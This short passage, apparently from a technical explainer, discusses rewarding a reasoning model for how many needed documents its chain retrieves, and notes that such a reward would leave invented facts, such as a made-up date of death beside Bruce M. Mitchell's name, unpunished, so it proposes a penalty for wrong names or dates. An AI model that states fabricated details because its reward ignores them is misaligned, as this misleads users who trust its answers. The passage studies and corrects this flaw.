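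A developer could also reward each chain for how many of the needed documents it retrieves. The model would then learn to write a name when it helps the retriever and to leave a mark when it doesn't, without anyone having to choose a confidence threshold. But this reward would not discourage false statements that don't harm the search. In the film question, an invented date of death next to Bruce M. Mitchell's name might still retrieve the right article, so the reward would also need a penalty for each wrong name or date.
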